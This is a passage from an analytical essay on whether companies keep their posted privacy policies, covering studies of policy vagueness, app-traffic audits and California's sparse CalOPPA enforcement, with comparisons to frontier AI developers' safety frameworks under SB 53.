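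Nonbinding plans may even be more ambitious, because a plant manager in Massachusetts can list every possible reduction without being legally required to make it. A developer's lawyers know that failing to follow any specific commitment in an SB 53 framework could be a violation. If they respond as the model predicts, frameworks will be specific about precautions the developer would take anyway and vague about those that could delay a release.

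## Studies of what privacy policies say and who reads them

Privacy policies offer the longest record for testing these predictions. Companies were writing them in the late 1990s, and CalOPPA has made it unlawful to break them since July 2004. If the incentive model is right, most policies should cover the required topics but commit companies to little. The exceptions should come from companies whose customers care enough about privacy to reward stricter promises.

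### Length and readability since the 1990s

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996, so researchers can recover policies that companies have since replaced. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) collected 1,071,488 English-language policies from this archive, covering more than 130,000 websites. About 910,000 remained after they removed duplicates and other unsuitable pages. The median policy grew by about 74%, from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019.

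*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner 2022) covers a smaller set of mostly popular sites, with 56,416 different policy texts from 2,181 sites. The average policy had 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. These averages are higher than the medians partly because popular sites write longer policies and partly because a few very long policies, such as Microsoft's, which would take two and a half hours to read, raise the average.

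Policies have also become harder to read. Amos and colleagues used a formula that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, and the median rose from 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, or from the end of high school to the start of college. Wagner's main measure was the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which a higher number means an easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

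The average Flesch reading-ease score of privacy policies fell from 37 in 2001 to 31 in 2021, which means they became harder to read. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45, and only 6.7% of the 2021 privacy policies scored higher than that.

These formulas measure how hard a policy is to read, not how much it promises. "We delete records after 90 days" has six words and ten syllables and scores about 60. "We delete records when we like" has six words and eight syllables and scores about 88. A customer would find the second sentence easier, but a prosecutor could enforce only the first. Length doesn't measure how much a policy promises either, since a company may lengthen its policy by adding firm commitments or by adding exceptions.

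### How far policies met recommended terms

A more direct approach is to check which protections a policy contains. *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016) examined 249 policies, most of them collected in 2013, from seven online markets, including dating, gaming and cloud storage. Two law students read each policy and recorded which of 49 terms appeared. The study then compared 27 of the terms with voluntary privacy guidelines that the FTC published in 2012.

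The average policy met 38% of the guidelines, or about ten of the 27. Only about 10% of policies met the guideline on periodic review of security measures. CalOPPA requires few of the terms in the guidelines, so the 38% mostly reflects what companies chose to offer. Some companies seem to have missed even what the law required. About one policy in six gave no date of last update, although CalOPPA had required an effective date for nine years and every company in the sample did business in the United States.

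The same study checked whether policies that claimed to meet a stricter outside standard contained the terms it required. Under the Safe Harbor agreement, which the EU's highest court struck down in 2015, American companies could handle Europeans' data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. They had to state in their policies that they complied, and the FTC could treat a false claim as deception. Of the 249 policies, 47 claimed compliance. On average, those 47 contained 30% of the 19 Safe Harbor terms that Marotta-Wurgler checked, and the best contained 58%. Policies that did not claim compliance contained an average of 18%.

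The legal risk of a false claim was therefore associated with an improvement of at most 12 percentage points, and some of that gap may exist because more careful companies were more likely to join. Some members may have followed principles that their policies didn't mention. But the agreement required them to disclose many of their practices, so omitting those was itself a failure to comply that anyone could have found by reading the policy.

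### How researchers score vagueness

A policy can include a recommended term and still commit the company to very little. To measure this, Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues started from a list of 40 vague terms that experts had found in 15 policies (*A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, 2016). The terms fall into four groups: conditions such as "as needed", generalizations such as "normally", verbs of possibility such as "may", and loose quantities such as "some".

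Bhatia and colleagues ranked the terms by vagueness by asking people to compare statements in pairs. They analyzed the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength. The chance that people pick item A over item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If "may" had a strength of 3 and "normally" had 1 (invented figures), people would judge "may" vaguer three times out of four.

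Lebanoff and Liu (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, scored whole sentences for vagueness. They took about 4,500 sentences from 100 policies, choosing only sentences that contained at least one of the 40 terms. Five paid online workers read each sentence, marked its vague words, and rated it from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague). The sentence's score was the average of the five ratings.

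One sentence in the collection lists the user's card number and income level, then adds "any other information that would normally be considered confidential". At least two workers marked each of the words "any", "other" and "normally", and the workers' ratings gave the sentence a score of 3. The added phrase leaves the reader to guess whether the sentence also covers a home address.

The average vagueness score was 2.4, and about 22% of the sentences scored 3 or more. Lebanoff and Liu chose sentences that were likely to be vague, so whole policies are probably clearer than this sample. The ratings are also rough, since at least three of the five workers agreed on a score for only 47% of the sentences.

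### Whether policies have become vaguer

Belcheva, Ermakova and Fabian (2023), in *Understanding Website Privacy Policies*, trained a language model on those ratings and applied it to the Amos collection for 2009 to 2019. Over that period, the share of vague statements in the text rose, the share of clear ones fell, and reassuring phrases such as "we value your privacy" became more common. Simple word counts show a similar trend. The share of policies containing the phrase "may collect" varied by 22 percentage points in the analysis by Amos and colleagues, who listed it among the fastest-growing phrases. By 2021, 72% of the sentences in Wagner's collection of policies contained at least one word from a list of obscuring terms, such as "mainly" or "significant".

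Counts of words such as "may" somewhat overstate how vague privacy policies are. Lebanoff and Liu pointed out that in a sentence telling users they may post to a website, "may" gives permission and is not vague.

The largest recent study found almost no change in how general the terms in privacy policies are. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASH*, scored 75,145 policies from 475 industries, covering 2016 to 2025. Their method uses a hierarchy of 8,229 terms, with general terms such as "information" near the top and specific ones such as "email address" near the bottom. More general terms score higher. If a sentence explains a general term with examples, the method averages the scores of the term and its examples. For instance, if "information" scores 100 and "email address" scores 20, the score for "information" falls to 60 in "information such as your email address". A policy's score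 is the average across its sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The average policy scored 82.13 in 2016 and 81.99 in 2025. Scores typically differ between policies by about six points, so a fall of 0.14 over nine years is negligible. Policies grew from 60 sentences to 67 and explained their general terms slightly more often. But only about half of updates made a policy less vague, which is roughly what would happen if companies ignored clarity when revising.

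The two results can both be right, because the studies measured different things over different years. Changing "will" to "may" would make a sentence vaguer to most human readers but would probably have little effect on the score Zhou and colleagues use.

That score is also a poor guide to whether a promise is enforceable. When 44 people rated ten sentences, their ratings broadly followed the computed scores, with one clear exception, a promise that a company would "not sell or rent your personal data" to others for marketing. People rated it clear or neutral, while the method scored it as highly vague, and a legal expert agreed with the method because the policy had not defined its terms. Yet the promise would be useful to a prosecutor because, even if it is uncertain exactly what counts as "personal data," a company that sold its customer list to an advertiser would plainly have broken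 it.

Zhou and colleagues also compared industries. Hospitals and health care companies had the least vague policies, and oil, gas and mining companies had the vaguest. The researchers think strict rules on health data probably explain why health care policies are less vague. That is plausible, and it would suggest that regulation can make policies clearer as well as longer. But hospitals also know fairly precisely what data they collect and why, which makes a clear policy easier to write. Large companies' policies were about as vague as small ones', even though large companies can afford better lawyers.

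### What CalOPPA can take credit for

Privacy policies were spreading before California required them. According to Amos and colleagues, surveys by the FTC and the business scholar Mary Culnan between 1998 and 2000 found that American websites were rapidly adopting policies, though the policies were often patchy. A 1998 federal law on children's privacy and the threat of more regulation had pushed many popular sites to post them.

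Amos and colleagues write that CalOPPA "quickly became a de facto national privacy policy requirement" after 2004, and almost all commercial websites had a policy by the time of Marotta-Wurgler's study. CalOPPA probably led some of the remaining sites to post one and made it riskier for others to take theirs down, but the number of sites it affected is unknown.

The large archives can't supply the number. Nearly 80% of the policies that Amos and colleagues analyzed date from 2010 or later, so relatively few are from the years around 2004. Their software also found a policy for only 37% of the archived home pages of the 1,000 most popular sites. Most of the others presumably had a policy that the software missed or the archive never saved. A rise in the number of archived policies could therefore reflect better archiving rather than more companies posting policies.

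A deeper problem is the lack of a comparison group. Bennear could measure the effect of pollution-planning laws because some states had them and others didn't. CalOPPA applied from the start to commercial websites anywhere that collected personal information from Californians, so it left few American companies out. Foreign websites are a poor substitute because many were subject to their own countries' privacy laws. British regulators reported in 2002 that websites in the UK were also adopting privacy policies quickly, and that the policies' content was uneven.

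It is also unclear whether CalOPPA changed what policies say. Between 1998 and 2001, policies came to disclose more about how sites collected and shared data, and between 2001 and 2003 they grew longer and harder to read. Both trends continued after the law took effect, but they might have done so without it.

The best evidence that CalOPPA changed what companies wrote comes from its 2013 Do Not Track amendment. Engineers had proposed the browser signal in 2009, but Wagner found that mentions of it in privacy policies began to climb in 2014, the year after the amendment passed. By 2021 almost 32% of policies mentioned it, and nearly all of those stated that the site did not honor it. Companies have little reason to volunteer that they ignore their users' requests, so the amendment probably caused the increase, though judging by the policies it led almost no sites to honor the signal.

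CalOPPA lets companies choose how to announce changes to their policies, and here too they tended to choose the easiest methods. In 2021, 73% of policies had a statement about changes. Of these, 34% promised a notice in the policy itself and 37% a notice on the website, while only 22% promised to contact users personally. Some of the policies counted as lacking a statement may have one, because Wagner labeled the text with software that misses some passages.

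### What changed after the GDPR and the CCPA

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their data that a company's policy can't remove, such as the right, in many circumstances, to have it deleted. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gave Californians narrower rights from January 2020. Both laws require companies to explain these rights.

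Policies changed sharply in response to the GDPR. Roughly 20% of the sites in Wagner's collection had been revising their policies each month, and in mid-2018 more than 40% did. The share of policies using terms from the regulation, such as "erasure" and "data portability", rose by 10 to 20 percentage points per term. Amos and colleagues found that policies with GDPR-related phrases gained an average of 136 lines in the first half of 2018, compared with 15 for other policies.

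Wagner came closest to having a comparison group by separating policies that eventually mentioned each law from those that never did:

| | Policies that mention the law | Policies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, March to June 2018 | 928 words longer | 159 words longer |
| CCPA, December 2019 to June 2020 | 1,104 words longer | 164 words shorter |

The changes in the right-hand column were small enough to be due to chance. The gap is good evidence that the laws caused companies to write more, but weak evidence of anything else, because companies sorted themselves into the two groups. A company that mentions the GDPR probably has more European customers and more lawyers than one that doesn't. Adding a section on a new law also makes a policy longer, whatever the section contains.

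Researchers disagree about whether the new text was better. Wagner concluded that the laws had mainly produced "more bloated privacy policies" describing more invasive practices. But when a policy first mentions location tracking, the company may have been doing it for years, in which case the new policy is more honest. According to Amos and colleagues, an earlier study by Linden and colleagues compared policies from 2016 and 2019 and found that disclosures had generally become more specific.

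Since August 2020, California's rules under the CCPA have required a privacy policy to state, for each category of personal information, which categories of outside parties receive it. CalOPPA requires a policy to list both kinds of categories but not to match them. In *Fighting the Fog*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021) read the policies of 95 of the 100 most popular websites in the United States in February 2021. Of the 82 different policies that described sharing, 62 did not fully match the categories of information to the categories of recipients. Seventeen did not list the categories of information shared.

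The companies also interpreted the law differently. The CCPA lets people opt out of the "sale" of their data and defines a sale to include exchanging data for something valuable other than money. In 47 of the 86 policies, the company said it did not sell personal information, but 34 of those 47 also disclosed sharing data with advertisers or for targeted advertising, which some other companies described as a possible sale. Chen and colleagues blamed both the companies and the law's loose definitions, and suggested that weak enforcement had contributed.

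Like a company's own promise, a minimum standard for content can therefore fail if its wording is unclear or nobody checks compliance. It still has the large advantage that customers can have a right that the policy doesn't mention. Of the 47 policies that denied selling data, 36 did not mention the right to opt out, although the rules required them to. If one of those companies was selling data, its customers could still opt out. Under CalOPPA alone, a customer has only the protections that the company chose to write down.

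Studies of policy text also understate what the GDPR and the CCPA achieved, because a company may have begun deleting data on request while its policy became longer and harder to read.

### Who reads privacy policies

In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that a typical American internet user would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. They valued that time at $781 billion for the whole country. The estimate assumes that each person visits 1,462 different websites a year and spends about ten minutes on each policy, reading 250 words a minute.

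Wagner repeated the exercise with a different set of policies and got 190 hours for 2008 and more than 400 hours for 2021, when the average policy took 17 minutes to read. Almost nobody reads policies this way, so the $781 billion is not a real loss, but it shows why ignoring them is sensible for most people. They would spend 17 minutes on a document that they can't negotiate and that the company may soon replace.

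Experiments confirm that people skip privacy policies. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited university students to join a fictitious social network. Most skipped its privacy policy, and almost none noticed a clause in its terms of service requiring them to hand over their first-born child. Students may be less careful than other adults, but the clause was far more alarming than anything in a normal policy.

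People who do read privacy policies often misunderstand them. Belcheva and colleagues cite a study of policies from popular websites in which 18% of participants reported difficulty understanding the text, but more than half did not understand it. Chen and colleagues showed 364 Californians excerpts from real policies and asked what the company could do with their data. Inconsistent wording confused them, and many did not know how the CCPA uses terms such as "sale" and "service provider". These respondents read short excerpts at a researcher's request, so ordinary customers probably understand less.

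Many people also misunderstand the term "privacy policy." In a series of national surveys that began in 2003, Joseph Turow and colleagues found that many American adults wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information. For these people, a policy that allows unlimited sharing is as reassuring as one that forbids it. CalOPPA may have spread the mistake, since it requires a noticeable link to the policy but sets no minimum for what the policy must protect.

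### Whether customers reward better policies

Widespread ignorance doesn't settle the question, because a company might improve its policy to keep a small number of careful customers, or to avoid bad publicity from journalists who read it. If so, policies should be strictest where customers care most about privacy. Marotta-Wurgler found some evidence of this. The figures below are the average share of the FTC's 2012 guidelines that policies in each market met:

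| | All 249 policies | Adult sites | Cloud computing | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guidelines | 38% | 53% | 41% | 33% |
| Notice of practices | 45% | 68% | 44% | 41% |
| Sharing data | 36% | 68% | 35% | 17% |
| Security | 41% | 51% | 57% | 42% |

Pornographic sites, whose visitors have an obvious reason to want secrecy, promised the strictest limits on sharing data. Cloud storage companies, which hold customers' files, promised the most on security. Gaming companies, whose customers have less to hide, kept the most freedom to share. The pornographic sites' policies averaged 1,356 words, about 800 fewer than the average for the full sample, and none of these sites claimed to follow an outside standard.

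This is the best evidence that customers can influence what a policy promises, but the sample included only 17 adult sites. Those sites also collected little personal information, so they gave up less by promising not to share it than a social network would. A better test would have used an event that suddenly changed competition over privacy in one market and not others, but Marotta-Wurgler knew of none.

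Other results in the study don't fit the theory well. Within each market, more popular sites did not have more protective policies. Sites that charged their users met a smaller share of the guidelines than sites that didn't, by about three percentage points, though that difference was only marginally significant. If customers generally rewarded good policies, paying customers should have been able to demand better ones.

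Customers may respond to signals that are easier to see than the policy itself, such as the privacy seals that certification companies sell to websites. Research that Marotta-Wurgler reviews suggests that these seals can mislead them. In one survey, many people believed that sites with seals offered the strongest protection. Companies with poor practices have the most to gain from that trust when nobody checks the seals, and Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the largest seller, were significantly more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without one.

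The pattern across markets is discouraging for frontier AI. A person who visits an adult site suffers directly if the site shares a record of the visit, so they have a reason to choose a careful site. Most of the people an AI-assisted attack would harm are not choosing between AI developers. A developer's large business customers might read its framework closely, as companies that buy cloud storage seem to read security terms, but they would mainly look for risks to themselves.

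A company's own employees use its privacy policy the most. Bradley points out in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* that they consult it to decide whether a new project is allowed. They will tend to read it in the company's favor, so it restrains them only if it is clear enough that even a favorable reading forbids the project. At the shoe shop, a promise to delete records "after 90 days" would stop a marketing manager who wanted to keep old ones. If the policy instead promised deletion at an "appropriate" time, the manager could easily decide that meant next year.

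## Tests of company practice against posted privacy policies

Studying the text of a privacy policy cannot show whether the company follows it, so researchers compare policies with what companies' software does. They have mostly tested phone apps, because someone who controls the phone can record what an app sends and to whom.

### One broken promise from start to finish

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) introduced PoliCheck, a program that checks apps' practices against their posted privacy policies. One mismatch it found was in Furby BOOM!, a game with more than 10 million downloads.

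The researchers ran the game on a phone with a modified version of Android that logged each time an app read sensitive data. One program tapped the screen at random while another decrypted and recorded the game's network traffic. The researchers searched the traffic for the phone's own details, including encoded copies, and found its IMEI, a number that identifies a single handset. The game had sent the IMEI to an address that PoliCheck matched to Unity, which makes the game's engine.

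PoliCheck then broke the game's privacy policy into simple statements about who collects what, and marked each one as an admission or a denial. In one denial, the developer wrote that its apps "do not send the device ID or IP address" to itself or any third party. An IMEI is a kind of device ID and Unity is a third party, so the denial covered this transmission. PoliCheck found no other sentence that allowed the transmission and recorded a contradiction.

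A prosecutor would still have to prove the state of mind that CalOPPA requires. The developer might reply that it did not know Unity's code sent the number. That would be a fair defense against a charge of knowing breach but a weaker one against a charge of negligence, because the developer could have run the same test before making the promise.

### No policy, silence and contradiction

Many published mismatch rates combine companies that broke a promise with companies that never made one. A clause requiring a company to comply with its own policy clearly applies only when the company does something the policy rules out. A company with no policy can't violate one. A company whose policy omits something its app does may have violated CalOPPA's disclosure duty, but it hasn't violated its policy unless the policy claims to be complete, as in "we collect only your email address".

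In the largest study, *MAPS* (2019), Zimmeck, Story and colleagues scanned the code of 1,035,853 free Android apps in the spring of 2018 for functions that read locations, contact details or identifiers. They counted a "potential compliance issue" whenever an app had such a function and no policy disclosed it. The average app had 2.89 of these issues. But 49.1% of the apps had no link to a policy, and the researchers counted issues the same way whether the policy was missing, didn't mention the practice or denied it.

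Three other studies allow a rough separation. Andow and colleagues ran PoliCheck on 13,796 Android apps that had readable policies and sent sensitive data. Okoyomon, Samarin and colleagues, in *On The Ridiculousness of Notice and Consent*, searched the policies of 68,051 Android apps for key phrases and compared them with traffic records from the same testing system Andow's team used. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Apple doesn't let outside software operate the headset, so the researchers strapped it to a makeup-training head and built a device that imitated a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard. The system explored each app for 20 minutes.

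| Study | Apps compared with their policies | Silence | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andow and colleagues | 13,796 | 37% had undisclosed transmissions but no contradiction | 5% did something their policy denied |
| Okoyomon and colleagues | 68,051 | 11% sent identifiers to third parties but had policies that never mentioned any | 4% claimed to protect data but sent identifiers unencrypted |
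| Xiong and colleagues | 212 | 65% sent data their policy did not mention | 6% did something their policy denied |

Contradictions were much rarer than omissions in all three studies. Andow and colleagues reported that up to 42.4% of apps omitted or incorrectly disclosed their practices, but only 719 apps, or 5.2%, contradicted their policies. A table in the same paper gives 788. Xiong and colleagues also found 81 apps whose policies attributed data collection to the wrong company, usually the developer instead of an outside analytics firm. Those policies are misleading, but sending the data to another company doesn't clearly break a promise unless the developer promised that nobody else would receive it.

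The 4% from Okoyomon and colleagues is the least certain of the contradiction figures. They found 9,424 apps that sent personal identifiers without TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic. Of these, 28.4% had policies claiming to protect data. But one developer promised only "commercially reasonable security measures", so a prosecutor would have to prove that skipping encryption was unreasonable. That seems achievable, since Okoyomon and colleagues describe TLS as one of the most basic steps a developer can take, but it is harder than proving that an app sent an IMEI.

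Undisclosed data practices seem to have increased as apps did more with user data. *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021) covered 5,240 app releases from 2008 to 2016 and found a steady increase in undisclosed data collection. Zimmeck and colleagues also found more potential compliance issues in recently updated apps, although those apps disclosed a larger share of their data practices.

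### Vague policies rarely fail

An app can pass these tests because its policy rules out almost nothing. PoliCheck treats a vague disclosure as consistent with an app's conduct, so a policy saying that "third parties" may collect "information" covers nearly any transmission. About 55% of transmissions to third parties passed only because of wording like this. Statements naming both the exact data and the exact recipient covered 0.5% of all transmissions. Researchers sometimes have to be even more lenient. If a policy didn't specify which data the company shared, *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) counted it as disclosing that the company shared everything the app collected.

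The 5.2% contradiction rate understates how often companies broke specific promises, because an app can't contradict a denial that its policy doesn't contain. Only 4,299 of the policies in Andow and colleagues' study contained any denial that someone collected or shared data. The 719 contradictions amount to about 17% of those policies.

This fits the incentive model's prediction that companies will avoid firm promises, though many developers may have just copied a vague policy. Okoyomon and colleagues found the same sentences, including the same spelling and formatting mistakes, in many policies. Whatever the reason for the wording, the developer of Furby BOOM! could have avoided the contradiction by deleting one sentence from its policy and continuing to send the IMEI.

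Some policies contradict themselves. The policy for the game Bowmasters stated that users' data was not given to third parties "for them to market to you", but elsewhere allowed advertising companies to collect it for targeted ads. PoliCheck found such conflicts in 1,101 apps. A prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that the more protective statement takes precedence.

### Language models as policy readers

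Recent studies use language models to read the policies, which makes it easier to test apps in languages other than English. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,611 apps from Spain's Google Play store. Of these, 99.8% had a policy link, compared with about half in the 2018 scan, but the Spanish sample consisted of popular commercial apps and public-sector apps, not the whole store. Some links led to other kinds of pages, leaving 2,187 apps with genuine policies.

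Of those apps, 22.5% sent at least one category of data that their policy didn't declare. The rate was 49.5% for public-sector apps and 15.1% for commercial ones. More than 95% of the undeclared items were the phone's model or software build number. Neither would let anyone contact a particular person, so CalOPPA probably wouldn't require a policy to mention them. The method also doesn't distinguish policies that fail to mention a practice from policies that deny it, so it can't show how many apps broke a promise.

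*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and Mahanti, 2026) combined language models with a scan of apps' code and found that privacy policies disclosed 66.8% of the apps' potential accesses to sensitive data, such as location and financial information. Like the 2018 scan, this measures access to data that the apps may not have sent to anyone.

Language models seem better at identifying what a privacy policy covers than at finding contradictions in it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten popular apps. In checking for disclosures that the GDPR requires, the best setup had an F1 score of 94%, against 48% for an older specialized tool. F1 combines the share of a tool's findings that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. When the models looked for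 contradictions within a policy, at best 26.3% of the ones they reported were real.

PolicyLint, the older program that PoliCheck uses to read policies, reported five contradictions in the same ten policies, and all five were false. This gives reason to doubt PoliCheck's results but doesn't test them directly, because PoliCheck compares a policy with an app's behavior, not one sentence with another. Newer language models may do better, but for now someone has to read the sentences behind each reported contradiction before accusing a company.

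### Errors and disputed definitions

Andow and colleagues checked a sample of PoliCheck's findings by hand. After setting aside 27 transmissions they couldn't classify, they confirmed 35 of 38 contradictions but only 18 of 25 omissions. Most of the false omissions arose because the program missed a disclosure spread over several sentences. *PoliGraph* (2022), which applied a later tool to 8,757 apps from the same collection, also found that PoliCheck had missed clear disclosures. PoliCheck's omission rates are therefore probably too high, while its contradictions are more reliable.

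Even when researchers confirm that a company's practice contradicts its privacy policy, the company may be able to dispute the contradiction in court. The most common confirmed contradictions involved sending advertising or device identifiers to three outside companies. In 63.4% of these, the policy denied that third parties collected "personally identifiable information". Andow and colleagues counted advertising identifiers as personal, partly because about three-quarters of the companies that received them also received a permanent identifier. A developer could reply that it had used the term more narrowly, and it is debatable whether an advertising identifier meets CalOPPA's definition.

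PoliCheck flagged 75 transmissions from eight apps by the games publisher Nazara as contradictions of its privacy policy, which promised not to "sell or rent" personal information for marketing without consent. The apps sent locations and device identifiers to advertising and analytics companies. These transmissions may not have broken the promise, because an app can send data to an advertiser without selling it, and Andow and colleagues did not establish whether users had consented.

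Code scans can help an agency choose which apps to investigate, but their findings need more checking before anyone can rely on them. Zimmeck and colleagues' system had an average F1 score of 71% across the 26 practices they could evaluate. They also tried it with the FTC on nine popular children's apps. Manual tests confirmed 47 of the 60 practices it flagged, ruled out ten, and left three unresolved. One app had a one-line policy denying that it collected or disclosed any personal information, although third-party code in the app read device identifiers. The FTC would still have needed evidence that the data left the phone to prove a violation of the federal children's privacy law.

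Xiong and colleagues' system found 151 of the 157 violations that people found by exploring a set of apps manually. This shows that the system explores apps well, but not that it reads policies correctly, because the manual check used the same rules for matching data to policies.

Traffic tests can also miss violations, since an app may send data only from a screen that the testing software never reaches. A test that records no transmission is therefore weak evidence that the app never sends the data, though a recorded transmission is good evidence that it did.

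### What happens on a company's servers

Outsiders can't track data once it reaches the company. Andow and colleagues found 35 apps that sent data such as locations or phone numbers to their developers, whose policies allowed them to pass it on to third parties. Network traffic recorded on the phone can't show whether the developers shared the data.

The shoe shop that broke its 90-day deletion promise could go undetected for the same reason. A tester could open an account with a unique email address and wait 91 days. An advertisement sent to that address afterward would prove that the shop still had the address, but if none came, the tester would not know whether the shop had deleted it. Promises about which employees can see data, or how the company uses it internally, are just as hard to test.

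Outsiders can partly check whether websites honor the opt-outs they offer, but there is less evidence about websites than about apps. A tester can opt out of tracking and see whether the tracker still collects data from the browser. According to *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (2024), Bui and colleagues built a tool that compares trackers' opt-out offers with their practices and found discrepancies at 11 trackers. This shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. If a tracker still has to receive some data to deliver a page, the tester can't see whether the company adds the visit to the person's profile.

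### What outsiders could check in an AI framework

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check in a frontier AI framework. If a developer promises to release a safety report with each model, anyone can look for the report on release day. A missing report is itself a departure from the promise, so silence is much stronger evidence here than in the app studies. Comparing saved copies of a framework can also reveal changes the developer never announced or justified.

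Comparing a framework with the developer's transparency reports also takes little effort, but it can't show which document is wrong. In a similar comparison of apps' privacy policies with the short privacy labels in Google's store, Moran and colleagues found at least one inconsistency in 70.8% of 2,047 apps. If a report mentions no outside assessment although the developer promised one in its framework, the developer may have skipped the assessment or left it out of the report. Either would violate SB 53, so the attorney general would have good reason to investigate.

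Testers can also use a released model much as researchers use an app. A single conversation could disprove a developer's promise that its model will refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent, but one bad answer proves very little if the developer promised only "measures to reduce" dangerous answers. Testers can't reach models that the company uses only internally.

Most of the other promises in a framework concern events inside the company. An outsider can't see whether senior staff reviewed the test results before a release, whether a two-week test stopped after ten days, or whether the model's weights were as secure as the developer claimed. If the developer announces that its safety committee approved a model, outsiders have no network traffic to compare with the announcement. The evidence would be in meeting minutes, test logs and employees' memories, so checking these promises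 takes an insider, an investigator or an auditor like those Illinois will require.

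## The record of enforcing privacy promises

Since July 2004, California has been able to penalize companies for breaking their own privacy policies. In the 22 years since, the attorney general appears to have brought only three public cases under CalOPPA, against Delta Air Lines in 2012, the fertility app Glow in 2020 and the delivery company DoorDash in 2024. The state accused Delta and Glow of departing from their own policies, but only the Glow case rested on promises the company had made and broken, and most of its claims fell under other laws.

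The true number could be slightly higher. The California Attorney General's list, *Privacy Enforcement Actions*, has 26 cases, the latest from November 2025, and only the DoorDash entry names CalOPPA. The Glow entry leaves out that case's CalOPPA claim and Delta is not listed, so other entries could also omit CalOPPA claims. But DataGrail, a privacy software company, names the same three cases in *DoorDash Reaches CCPA and CalOPPA Settlement With California Attorney General* and calls CalOPPA enforcement rare.

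### Warning letters to app makers

CalOPPA had "little activity" in its first eight years, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. In 2012 Attorney General Kamala Harris created a unit to enforce privacy law and began focusing on phone apps. At the time, 22 of the 30 most downloaded apps had no privacy policy, according to ZwillGen's *Leading Mobile App Platforms Sign Privacy Agreement with California AG* (2012).

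Harris started with the companies that ran the app stores. In February 2012, Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and the BlackBerry maker Research In Motion signed the *Joint Statement of Principles* (2012) from the California Attorney General's Office. They agreed to give developers a place to link to a privacy policy when submitting an app, to show users the link, and to let users report apps that broke the law. The statement was not legally binding, and developers could leave the link blank, but it recorded the attorney general's opinion that CalOPPA covers apps. Her office also warned that it would prosecute developers who did not follow their own policies, according to the Benton Institute's *California Attorney General Reaches Deal on App Privacy*.

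In October 2012, the California Attorney General's Office began sending warning letters about up to 100 apps, starting with the most popular. The letters gave companies 30 days to post a privacy policy and mentioned fines of up to $2,500 for each download, according to the office's *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Notifies Mobile App Developers of Non-Compliance* (2012). SC Magazine's *California sues Delta Air Lines over mobile privacy* names United Airlines and the restaurant booking service OpenTable among the companies the state contacted.

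These letters are the main reason to think the law may have had an effect despite the small number of lawsuits. A company that posts its missing policy within CalOPPA's 30-day grace period never appears in a court record. Delta is the only recipient the state is known to have sued. If most of the others posted policies, the office achieved a lot with 100 letters. Outsiders could not easily check this because, as Inside Privacy's *California AG Puts Mobile App Developers on Notice* pointed out, the office did not publish the list of recipients.

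A large code scan by Zimmeck and colleagues found that about half of free Android apps linked to a privacy policy by 2018, but by then the app stores had added their own requirements. The letters also dealt only with missing policies, so they aren't evidence that companies began to follow the policies they posted. Because the grace period doesn't cover broken promises, there is less reason to think that many such cases ended before reaching court, though the attorney general could still have settled some privately.

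### People v. Delta Air Lines

Delta's Fly Delta app let passengers check in, rebook flights and save their location. It collected names, passport numbers, photographs and location data, and people had downloaded it millions of times since October 2010. Delta had a privacy policy on its website but none in the app. Harris's office wrote to the airline on 26 October 2012 and sued on 6 December, according to the California Court of Appeal's *People ex rel. Harris v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (2016). Inside Privacy's *Delta Succeeds in Dismissing California AG's First CalOPPA Case* reported that the suit was the first under CalOPPA.

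The state asked for $2,500 per violation. If each download counted as a violation, a million downloads would have meant $2.5 billion in penalties. But the 30-day grace period had ended only on 25 November, so Delta could have argued that only downloads in the 11 days after that counted.

The state's main claim was that Delta had failed to post a privacy policy for its app. It also claimed that the app did not comply with the policy on Delta's website. The lawyer Nigel Howard found the second claim "somewhat puzzling" in *Delta Sued for Failure to Include In-App Privacy Policy*, given the main claim that the app had no policy. He guessed the state would argue that the website policy did not mention some of the data the app collected, such as location.

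That would have been a weak use of the comply-with clause. Delta's website policy did not mention location data, let alone promise not to collect it. The state would have had to persuade a court that a company that lists the data it collects implicitly promises to collect nothing else. Delta could also have replied that the policy covered only the website.

No court decided the point. Delta argued that even if every fact in the complaint were true, federal law barred the suit, because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". A San Francisco judge agreed in May 2013 and dismissed the case without letting the state amend its complaint.

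The appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2016, reasoning that enforcing CalOPPA would interfere with the design of an app that Delta used to market its services, according to Justia's *Harris v. Delta Air Lines*. The judges found that the act did more than require disclosure, although their opinion quotes a 2003 legislative analysis of it that reads "Any policy will do", which suggests a very light burden. The act's "baseline requirements" could affect how Delta marketed itself and therefore its fares, and other states could add conflicting rules, according to Mondaq's *Upholds ADA Preemption of State Privacy Protection Law*.

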